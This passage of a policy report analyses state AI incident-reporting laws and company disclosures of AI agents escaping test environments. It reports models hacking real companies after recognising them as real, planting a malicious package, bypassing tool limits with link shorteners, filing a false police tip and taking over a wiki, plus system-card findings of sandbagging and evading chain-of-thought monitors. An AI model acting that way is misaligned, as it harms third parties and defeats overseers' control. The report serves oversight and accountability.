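| How hard was it for the model to get out? | Partly answered: a misconfigured gateway |
| What prompts and incentives did it have? | Open |
| How did its safeguards differ from those on released models? | Open |
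| How much effort did it take to regain control? | Partly answered: ten minutes |
| How did the company detect the event, and how fast? | Answered |
| How did it contain the event, and how fast? | Answered |
| Had it seen similar incidents before? | Open |
| How quickly did it alert the people affected? | Answered |
| Was the environment properly secured? | Partly answered: the gateway was faulty |
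| When and how will it use the model again? | Partly answered: use suspended |
| Is any harm continuing? | Partly answered: the agent has stopped |
| What does the company still not know? | Partly answered: the cause |

The form therefore doesn't stop a company from being informative, at least about the basic facts. But the longer description invites questions about the gateway that the 25-word one does not. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about voluntary disclosure, where companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A lawyer reviewing the draft would have a reason to cut it back to the shorter version, and the engineers could cite nothing in the statute to oppose the cut.

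### The New York and Illinois texts

The final version of New York's law (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act list the same four items as California's law, in the same words. Both also repeat California's 24-hour rule and optional amended report almost exactly, and both exempt incident reports from their state's public records laws.

When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, she complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was referring to developers' duties as a whole. The amended law still has the same unspecific list as California's of what an incident report must include.

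| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the deadline starts to run | On "discovering" the incident | On determining that it occurred, or on learning enough for a reasonable belief | On learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Contents listed in the duty to report itself | None | None | Date, reasons, short statement |
| Power to require more contents | None | The office may adopt rules | None for incident reports |
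| Named contact for official inquiries | None | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
| Yearly summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | From January 1, 2029 |

The "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder to put off a report by investigating slowly. Suppose the company in the example learns on March 9 that the conveyor broke the worker's wrist. In New York and Illinois it must report by March 12. In California the deadline is March 24, or March 17 if "discovering" the incident means discovering that the agent had escaped. New York's text is slightly ambiguous because it sets a deadline of 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and a company could argue that meeting either one is enough. That reading would make the reasonable-belief deadline almost pointless, so the office will presumably apply whichever deadline comes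 first. Illinois avoids the ambiguity by counting only from a reasonable belief.

Illinois is also the only one of the three states to specify the report's contents in the developer's own duty to report. That duty lists the date, the reasons and the short statement, while the question about internal use appears only in the description of the reporting channel. A company that left that question blank would have a fair argument that it had complied. Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to transmit "a compliant document", up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer could therefore be fined for leaving out the date, but probably not for writing a vague description. Smaller frontier developers must also file the reports, but this penalty clause does not cover them.

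#### Rules and follow-up questions

The rulemaking clause in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets New York's office consider reporting or publication requirements beyond the four items, and its examples include "post-critical safety incident information". A rule could therefore require developers to name the model, describe the cause and file a second report after investigating.

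Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no such power. It allows the agency to adopt regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for California's reporting rules. The substitute must be at least substantially equivalent to California's rules but need not require any report to the state. New York has a similar provision but requires the company to send the state a copy of each federal report.

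None of the three laws expressly gives an office the power to make a developer answer questions about an incident report. New York and Illinois come closest, because they forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement, set out for New York in the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, along with three contacts. The main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" under the law from the office or other governmental entities. Companies must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

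An official in Albany who received the 25-word report would know whom to call. The contact has to accept the official's questions, but New York's registration section sets no deadline for answering and no penalty for refusing. Smaller frontier developers don't have to name a contact. California has no registration, and its officials can ask questions but must rely on voluntary answers unless the attorney general opens an investigation, as Bonta did with OpenAI. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every incident report directly. That may speed up enforcement, but it also gives companies a reason to write less, because the official reading the report can sue them.

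#### Illinois's audits

Illinois requires yearly audits starting on January 1, 2028. Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site or take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

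The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which is section 10 of the act and contains the frontier AI framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the act does not tell auditors to check whether a company reported its incidents or how fully. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must comply with its own framework. If the company promises there to record every loss of control, the auditor has to check that it did so, and might come across an incident that nobody reported.

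The drafters may have intended the act's audits to cover incident reporting. Another section lets a developer follow a federal incident rule instead of Illinois's only if the federal rule requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to the act's own. That condition makes little sense unless someone thought the act's audits covered such reporting.

### What New York's office has done so far

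New York's new AI oversight office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026 the state announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, from the Ukrainian site Finance.ua.

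The registration portal was open by November, and large developers had until January 1 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the governor had also launched a research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The article does not mention the center reviewing incident reports.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that month, gives the most detailed account of the guidance. It reports that the department wants internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter and accepts amended incident reports when a developer learns more. It advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report. The guide mentions no rule, proposed or final, that adds to the four items. The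 times it advises companies to record would be useful in incident reports, but for now companies keep them in their own files.

### Whether to require more

A short form has advantages. In the first three days after an incident, the engineers who could write a full account are trying to contain it. Early explanations are also often wrong. The public account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, kept changing for weeks. Arnold and Llerena accept that where quick reporting would interfere with containment, a law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has resolved the event or officials ask for one.

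They also argue that a simple form allows a wider definition of an incident, since companies can reasonably report many more events if each report takes little effort. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. The three state laws combine a narrow definition with a simple form. A developer must report only after an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception, and a 25-word report can be enough.

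Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends that restraint, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation while rigid technical requirements would not. That is a weak objection to a form field for the model's name, which would not restrict anyone's research.

More specific questions would probably add little work to an incident report. In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which collects reports of cyberattacks, issued a new form with more specific questions. It asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or an attempt to trick people, and it uses the terms of a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. Consistent terms make it easier for the agency to compare reports, look for connections and warn other potential targets, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks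 cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). CISA estimates that a response takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. So far only federal civilian agencies have to report to it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes, so the estimate doesn't cover companies whose lawyers check every line for liability. Even several days of lawyers' time would be a modest expense after an AI model has injured someone.

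Lawmakers who want fuller reports could write fixed fields into the law, let an office set them by rule, or give officials the power to demand answers. Fixed fields would do the most good for the least effort. They could cover facts relevant to nearly every incident, namely the model's name, the affected party, the times of detection and containment, whether the danger continues, and whether anything similar has happened before. A company could fill them in before finishing its investigation, entering "not yet known" where necessary. Even an office with few staff could easily spot an empty or evasive answer. Officials would then have comparable answers to total in the yearly summaries.

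Form fields work badly for the most important questions after an unusual event, such as what prompts the model had and whether they pushed it toward breaking the rules. The answers will take pages and will differ each time. Officials need the power to ask these questions and staff who understand the answers. Without such staff, an office may not use that power.

A compulsory second report would help with both problems. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires follow-up reports on serious cyber incidents at banks and other financial firms. According to Mondaq's *AFM Publishes Letter Reminding Firms Of DORA Reporting Requirements*, a firm must send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as serious and no later than 24 hours after detecting it, an intermediate report within another 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the intermediate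 report. A firm that later decides the incident was not serious can inform the regulator and skip the remaining reports. The state laws require only the first report and make amending it optional.

The European system has not made firms report everything. In May 2026 the Dutch financial regulator wrote to the whole sector because it was receiving fewer reports than it expected while the media reported more cyber incidents, and it suspected that some firms were not complying. More demanding reporting requirements may discourage firms from classifying an incident as serious, although the regulator's letter does not establish that. American lawmakers who lengthen the form should expect companies to argue harder that an event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

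Rulemaking could improve the fields in an incident report, and it suits a list that officials will want to revise after each new kind of incident. It is slow, because an office has to propose a rule, hear objections and perhaps defend it in court. New York's office could start now, but in California the legislature would have to act before rulemaking could begin. In the meantime, Cal OES could add optional questions to its portal and see which companies leave them blank.

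## Company statements that cover many incidents at once

Most of what the public knows about AI models breaking into other people's systems comes from statements that companies chose to publish. Some of these cover several incidents. No law set their contents, so they show how much detail companies give when they can choose. Anthropic published two of these multi-incident statements ten weeks apart, and the first is much more specific than the second.

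### Anthropic's posts of July and October

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three outside organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

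Anthropic described the three cases separately. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

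The October 9 post, "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", groups its material by type of behavior. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases. Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university server's software to run commands on the server. Other models submitted real forms when they should not have. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it found on a local government's website to query the server behind a property map. Several models used link shorteners to get around length limits that Anthropic sets on its web tools to block unwanted actions.

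| | July 30 post | October 9 post |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | Three, in six test runs | No total |
| Models | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased research model | Several, including Haiku 4.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and an unreleased research model |
| Dates | The earliest in April | July 18 for a false tip to the police |
| Affected parties named | None | Most withheld, at the request of some of them |
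| Cause | Internet access left open by mistake | Mostly "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping |
| Event to discovery | Up to about three months | 72 days for the police tip |
| Discovery to notice | Three days, with one organization still out of reach on July 30 | Nine days for the police tip |

Meta made its disclosure the same summer. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES described the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together to California legislators, in terms that fit all three companies. His description gave no model, date or victim for Meta, so a legislator who wanted those details would have had to consult Meta's own account.

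### How many incidents were there?

In September, about six weeks after reporting three cases, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and reported a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, tried to abandon the task and could not because of a flaw in the test setup. It then got onto the internet by the route the other models had used, gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own figure, which no outsider could have done because only Anthropic and its partner had the transcripts.

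The figure also depends on what one counts. Anthropic reported that the July cases involved three organizations, six runs and 15 infected machines, so readers can choose which number to use. For October, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents it had found, and its spokesperson had not answered a request for further comment, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026), in which the Vietnamese site 24h relayed a Washington Post story.

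Some numbers came from a victim rather than the company. A State Department official told reporters that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department had processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems.

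Those 20 applications are hard to identify in Anthropic's post because at least two of its cases could fit. In one, the research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In the other, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The August and May applications might also belong to different cases. The year is uncertain too. Curi and colleagues give only the months, while *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), on the opinion site PJ Media, dates the larger batch to August 2025. If that is right, the department waited about 14 months for notice instead of two. An entry with a month, a model and a number of submissions would have settled these questions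 without naming the agency.

Anthropic's explanation of the July cases changed too. On July 30 it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model in a test. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two failures of the models themselves, which were motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence so as to keep believing that they were in a simulation) and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Readers could already have doubted the July diagnosis, because the July post also described Opus 4.7 continuing to act against a company that its own reasoning had identified as real. If Anthropic had published only its general conclusion, readers would have had no grounds for doubt until Anthropic revised it.

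### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms.

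The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes part of the tip, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", which was followed by the name of a street from the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but notes that further analysis may change its view.

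The Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website marked the false tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why the filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and stopped the testing process behind it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, and they then found it in the site's records. Company representatives met police officials the next day. On October 9, before Anthropic's post came out, the department published its own statement, citing "full government transparency and accountability".

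Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department's statement, which calls "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and demands safeguards against incidents that affect city systems "without the city's knowledge". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports the same complaint.

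The police counted two delays together. For 72 days Anthropic did not know about the tip. It had been reviewing transcripts since July, but it looked first for break-ins as serious as the ones it had already reported and only later for milder cases. For the other nine days it knew about the tip but had not told the police. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only those nine days. Shortening the first delay would take a rule that makes companies monitor what their models do on live websites.

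The nine-day delay is also harder to excuse. Anthropic presumably needed time to check the transcript and find the right person to call. But it told the police on a Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday and the White House on Friday, the day it published. That sequence suggests that it scheduled the notices around its publication date. In July, by contrast, it had contacted the affected organizations three days after identifying the incidents.

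The table sets what the police needed to know beside the October post's general statements and the particulars of the event.

| What the police needed to know | General statements | Particulars |
|---|---|---|
| Did this happen to us? | Models submitted forms on sites run by federal, state and local agencies | PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com |
| Which entry is it? | Nothing | July 18, 11:27 p.m. |
| Could it have misled a detective? | "Minimal real-world impact" | An invented sighting near a named street |
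| Is it still going on? | Anthropic has cut off live internet access for internal tests | The process that sent the tip stopped after September 28 |

The general statements alone would have given the department no reason to search its spam. Anthropic's post was much better because it included the wording of the tip and the name of the model, but it couldn't replace a phone call to the department. It left out the street, so nobody could use it to work out which murder the tip concerned. The police have not said which murder it was either. Keeping that from the public seems right, since the family did nothing to invite the attention.

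Other police forces are in a worse position. The test used randomly selected pages, and many cities have online tip forms. Anthropic says it notified each agency involved in the cases it identified, but without a total or a list of the kinds of site involved, other forces have to trust that it found every such submission and told everyone it needed to.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's July statement named Hugging Face but did not mention that a swarm of agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, in May and turned it into their own message board. After a report described the takeover on September 4, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

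None of the company's earlier statements had revealed the wiki. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research could hardly have revealed it either, because OpenAI let them examine only a period that began in late June.

OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. That activity might be the wiki or something much less serious. Such a statement isn't false, but the owner of a small website could read it without suspecting that it concerned them. A collective label such as "unintended actions" can likewise cover an event that the writer knows about and the reader does not, and even an honest writer may forget which events it was meant to cover.

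In September, OpenAI went on to disclose six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to Fortune. Giving a number is useful because people can then ask whether there were other incidents. That month OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. An AI expert whom Reuters interviewed suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or not disclosed, Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports.

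### Did any law require these disclosures?

No American statute required disclosure of these incidents. SB 53's injury categories don't apply because nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Its deception category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes the false information Haiku 4.5 gave to the police. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small to qualify as a frontier model. Anthropic's account of the July break-ins does not describe any model hiding its actions from the company.

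The nearest match is probably the use of link shorteners, which attracted little attention. Those models got around a control their developer had imposed, and a shortened link arguably disguises the original link. But it would be very hard to argue that this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and none of the three laws would have required anyone to tell the Philadelphia police. State data-breach laws generally require the business that held people's data to warn them, but a business can't warn anyone about a breach it hasn't noticed. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations in the July post, and neither had detected the intrusions.

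On October 9, acting without a statute, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies and gives no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force was still getting started a week later.

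The task force went further than any of the three state laws by telling Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public". But it did not define an incident or list what a disclosure must contain. Anthropic could therefore cite its October post as compliance, while an official who wanted the number of events could call the same post inadequate. The demand for public openness also conflicts with the wishes of the agencies that asked Anthropic not to name them.

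### Arguments for and against grouping

Grouping incidents makes patterns easier to see. Anthropic could call most of its October cases "persistence" only because it had compared cases involving a government form, a property map and a university server. Based on the July cases, the August post recommended that test prompts give models instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than merely state that there is no access. Three separate notices to three victims might never have led to that advice.

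But patterns drawn from an incomplete set of incidents can mislead. In July, Anthropic observed that only its newest model had stopped when it recognized that its target was real, and thought this consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It warned that three uncontrolled cases proved little. Readers could weigh the claim, and reconsider it when a fourth case turned up, because the post described each case separately as well as the pattern.

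Grouping events in one report saves work, especially when the events are minor. Nineteen visa applications from one faulty test don't need separate reports, and Anthropic reasonably treated four runs against one company as a single incident. Grouping saves much less work when the events have different victims. Anthropic had already notified each agency, so it had worked out what happened and when. Copying the date, the model and a one-line description of each event into a table would take an afternoon.

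Protecting victims is a better reason to withhold details. The October cases involved exposed tokens and a flaw in a university's software, and publishing names could have led attackers to systems that hadn't been repaired yet. That risk justifies leaving out names, but not the number of events. An entry can identify a victim as "a state agency" and still give the month and the model. Some victims also choose to speak publicly, as the Philadelphia police and the State Department did.

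The main objection to grouped statements is that they are hard to check. A regulator can't check the company's count against its own files if the company gives no total, and it can't decide whether an event met a legal definition without knowing which model did what to whom. 24h reported that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, called Anthropic's October disclosures insufficient and urged the company to investigate the causes further. Anthropic wrote of "unintended model actions", while the task force described the same cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use". A reader with a list of the events could judge which description was more accurate.

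Even a good list of incidents isn't enough for affected parties. The operators of a small wiki are unlikely to read AI companies' research posts, and even if they did, an entry that left out their name to protect them might not help them. They need a direct message that identifies the system and the time, explains what the model did and whether it has stopped, and gives them someone to call. A duty to send such a message would have required OpenAI to notify the wiki in May, or whenever it traced the activity to its own agents, whether or not the event was serious enough to report to a state.

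## OpenAI's system cards and the risk ratings its framework promised

Companies choose what to write in a post about an incident, but since January 2026 California has prescribed part of what they publish with each new frontier model. OpenAI's main publication about a new model is its system card, a long document. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for a family of three models, reports eight models' scores on a test of health advice to one decimal place. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, nevertheless accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, SB 53, because that card and two others left out risk ratings that the company had described in its own framework.

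### What the statute requires in a report on a model

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework and "comply with" it. The company decides what to commit to under each of the ten required topics, but it violates state law if it breaks those commitments.

The basic facts that SB 53 requires in every transparency report, such as the release date and intended uses, are few and simple. The risk summaries that a large developer must add are less clearly defined. The statute encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. It is stricter about which assessments a company must summarize, namely those "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework". If a company commits in its framework to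 assess a certain risk, its report on each model must summarize that assessment and its results.

Using a system card as the transparency report does not excuse a missing result, however much else the card contains.

The redaction rules don't either. A company that thought a rating would help attackers could redact it, tell readers it had done so, and keep the original for the required five years. But silently leaving the rating out is not a redaction, so the five-year rule does not apply, and a company that never wrote the rating down would have nothing to keep.

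### What OpenAI committed itself to in May

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that it is the frontier AI framework SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice. It covers four risk categories: cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

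According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, published by Fortune, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four risk categories and giving it a tier from one to three in each. The framework's wording is weaker. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory and expected monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. It defined three tiers for loss of control, but called them exploratory too, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

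Other passages are firmer. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. Before deployment, covered models undergo tests meant to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. The company reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It documents the results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and also publishes details in system cards.

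Someone who read the framework in May could therefore reasonably have expected a result with each new model for three of the four categories, probably as a tier, but nothing definite for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

### The September complaint

The Midas Project's analysis, which Fortune reported on September 14, covered the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. None of the cards assigned a tier. They reported results under the Preparedness Framework, an older document in which OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. The complaint stressed that this framework has no loss-of-control category. The omission is odd because OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test that summer.

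Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their rules and that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said it invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how OpenAI's practices align with particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two documents in much the same way when it announced the newer one in May.

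The cards discuss cyber and biological risk at length, so Forlini goes too far in reporting that they have no section corresponding to any of the four categories. The gap between the cards and the framework differs by category.

| Category | May framework | Three system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three tiers | GPT-5.6 rated High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, under the Preparedness Framework |
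| CBRN weapons | Three tiers, with tests mainly of biological and chemical risk | GPT-5.6 rated High for biological and chemical risk, under the Preparedness Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier or equivalent rating, though the cards report tests of misaligned behavior |

For cyber offense, a careful reader can work out the missing tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The May framework describes Tier 3 in nearly the same way, so adding "Tier 3" beside "Critical" would have told readers almost nothing new.

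The same exercise fails for loss of control. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert. It can also reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including by hiding things from people who monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control.

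In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could "sometimes" evade the company's monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

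The card includes a lot of evidence about loss of control, but OpenAI does not state in it whether that evidence puts Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2. "Sometimes" is less than "reliably", but OpenAI wrote in its framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it applied the same caution here, Astra probably belonged in Tier 2.

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card without a loss-of-control rating on July 9, the first day of the recorded hacking of Hugging Face. The card reported that the new models went beyond what users wanted more often than the previous model did, though rarely, and that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The breach does not disprove this, because OpenAI traced it mainly to a stronger, unreleased research model. But a loss-of-control rating would have given outsiders a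 dated judgment to compare with what GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, did that week.

The allegation about the June preview is the weakest of the three, because the preview may not count as deployment under SB 53, which excludes access given mainly for evaluation. OpenAI gave the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and wrote that it would keep testing during the preview. Whether this was deployment depends on whether the partners were mainly testers or mainly customers. All three allegations also assume that the models exceed SB 53's computing threshold, an assumption OpenAI did not dispute in its replies to Fortune.

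### What later system cards did

OpenAI had chances to add the tiers before the complaint. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a card for revised versions of two of the July models, again gave only Preparedness Framework ratings.

In September, after the complaint, OpenAI added four entries to the Astra card's change log. The entries covered corrected health scores, updated alignment tests, and new appendices on two smaller GPT-6 models and on Dots, the company's always-on agents. None of the entries mentions risk tiers.

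The next large release was GPT-6.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework and rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model at that level, and Mowshowitz gave it credit for admitting this openly.

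This card comes closer to assessing loss of control than the earlier ones did. Under self-improvement, which the May framework lists as one source of loss of control, OpenAI described how a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, or obtain credentials or model weights to run without authorization. The passages Mowshowitz quotes still give no loss-of-control tier, even though GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The ability to evade that monitoring is what separates Tier 2 from Tier 1.

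OpenAI may have come to prefer other methods. Its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review at each stage from research to release, and new "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. A good safety case would be more informative than a number from one to three. But if safety cases have replaced the tiers, OpenAI also has to publish a revised framework, not just a post about current practice.

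### Is an equivalent assessment enough?

OpenAI has not published a full legal argument on the missing tiers, but its replies and the text of the framework support one:

1. SB 53 requires summaries of a large developer's risk assessments and their results. It prescribes no scale or label.
2. The assessments have to be "pursuant to" the developer's framework, which can mean no more than being consistent with it.
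3. The May framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to OpenAI's legal duties.
4. An assessment under the Preparedness Framework is therefore also an assessment pursuant to the May framework.
5. The system cards summarize those assessments, and SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report.

The argument depends on the fourth step. That step holds for cyber offense, where the two scales describe nearly the same thing, and probably for biological and chemical weapons. A court that fined OpenAI for writing "Critical" instead of "Tier 3" would be punishing its choice of words. For loss of control, the step requires a corresponding assessment under the Preparedness Framework, and the only candidate with a rating is self-improvement. That rating doesn't cover misalignment or deception, which the May framework also lists as sources of the risk.

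OpenAI's framework describes estimates of the severity and probability of harm, but the published alignment results compare a model with its predecessor. A model can behave twice as well as the previous one and still be dangerous. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its alignment tests are the assessment and that the alignment section of each card is the summary. A reader does learn more from Astra's monitoring results than from a one-digit rating, but those results don't provide the estimates the framework describes.

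The case for the Midas Project's view takes the statute's words more literally:

1. SB 53 requires the results of assessments conducted pursuant to the developer's framework.
2. OpenAI has declared that the May document is that framework.
3. In it, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.
4. For each covered model, then, OpenAI either has such an estimate or has not followed its framework.
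5. If it has an estimate, it had to publish a summary of the result. If it has none, it failed to comply with its own framework, which is a separate violation.

OpenAI's best defense for omitting a tier is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". The company could say that it was not yet practicable to assign tiers it calls exploratory. That defense is weaker for a missing estimate, because the sentence about estimating loss-of-control risk has no such qualification. OpenAI would still owe readers its conclusion in some form, such as a statement that it judged the risk of severe harm to be low, with its reasons.

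The Midas Project's reading is therefore stronger on loss of control. The case is closer than its complaint suggests, though, because SB 53 sets no minimum for a summary and a judge might accept the alignment section as one. OpenAI has the stronger argument on the other categories.

The act's general provisions also tend to support the stricter reading. Courts must construe it "liberally" to carry out its purposes, and the legislature called for standardized and objective reporting in one of its findings. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A scale that stays the same from one model to the next serves that purpose better than test scores. In both its July and September cards, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards should generally not be compared directly with the new ones, because its tests and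 graders keep changing.

### The February complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

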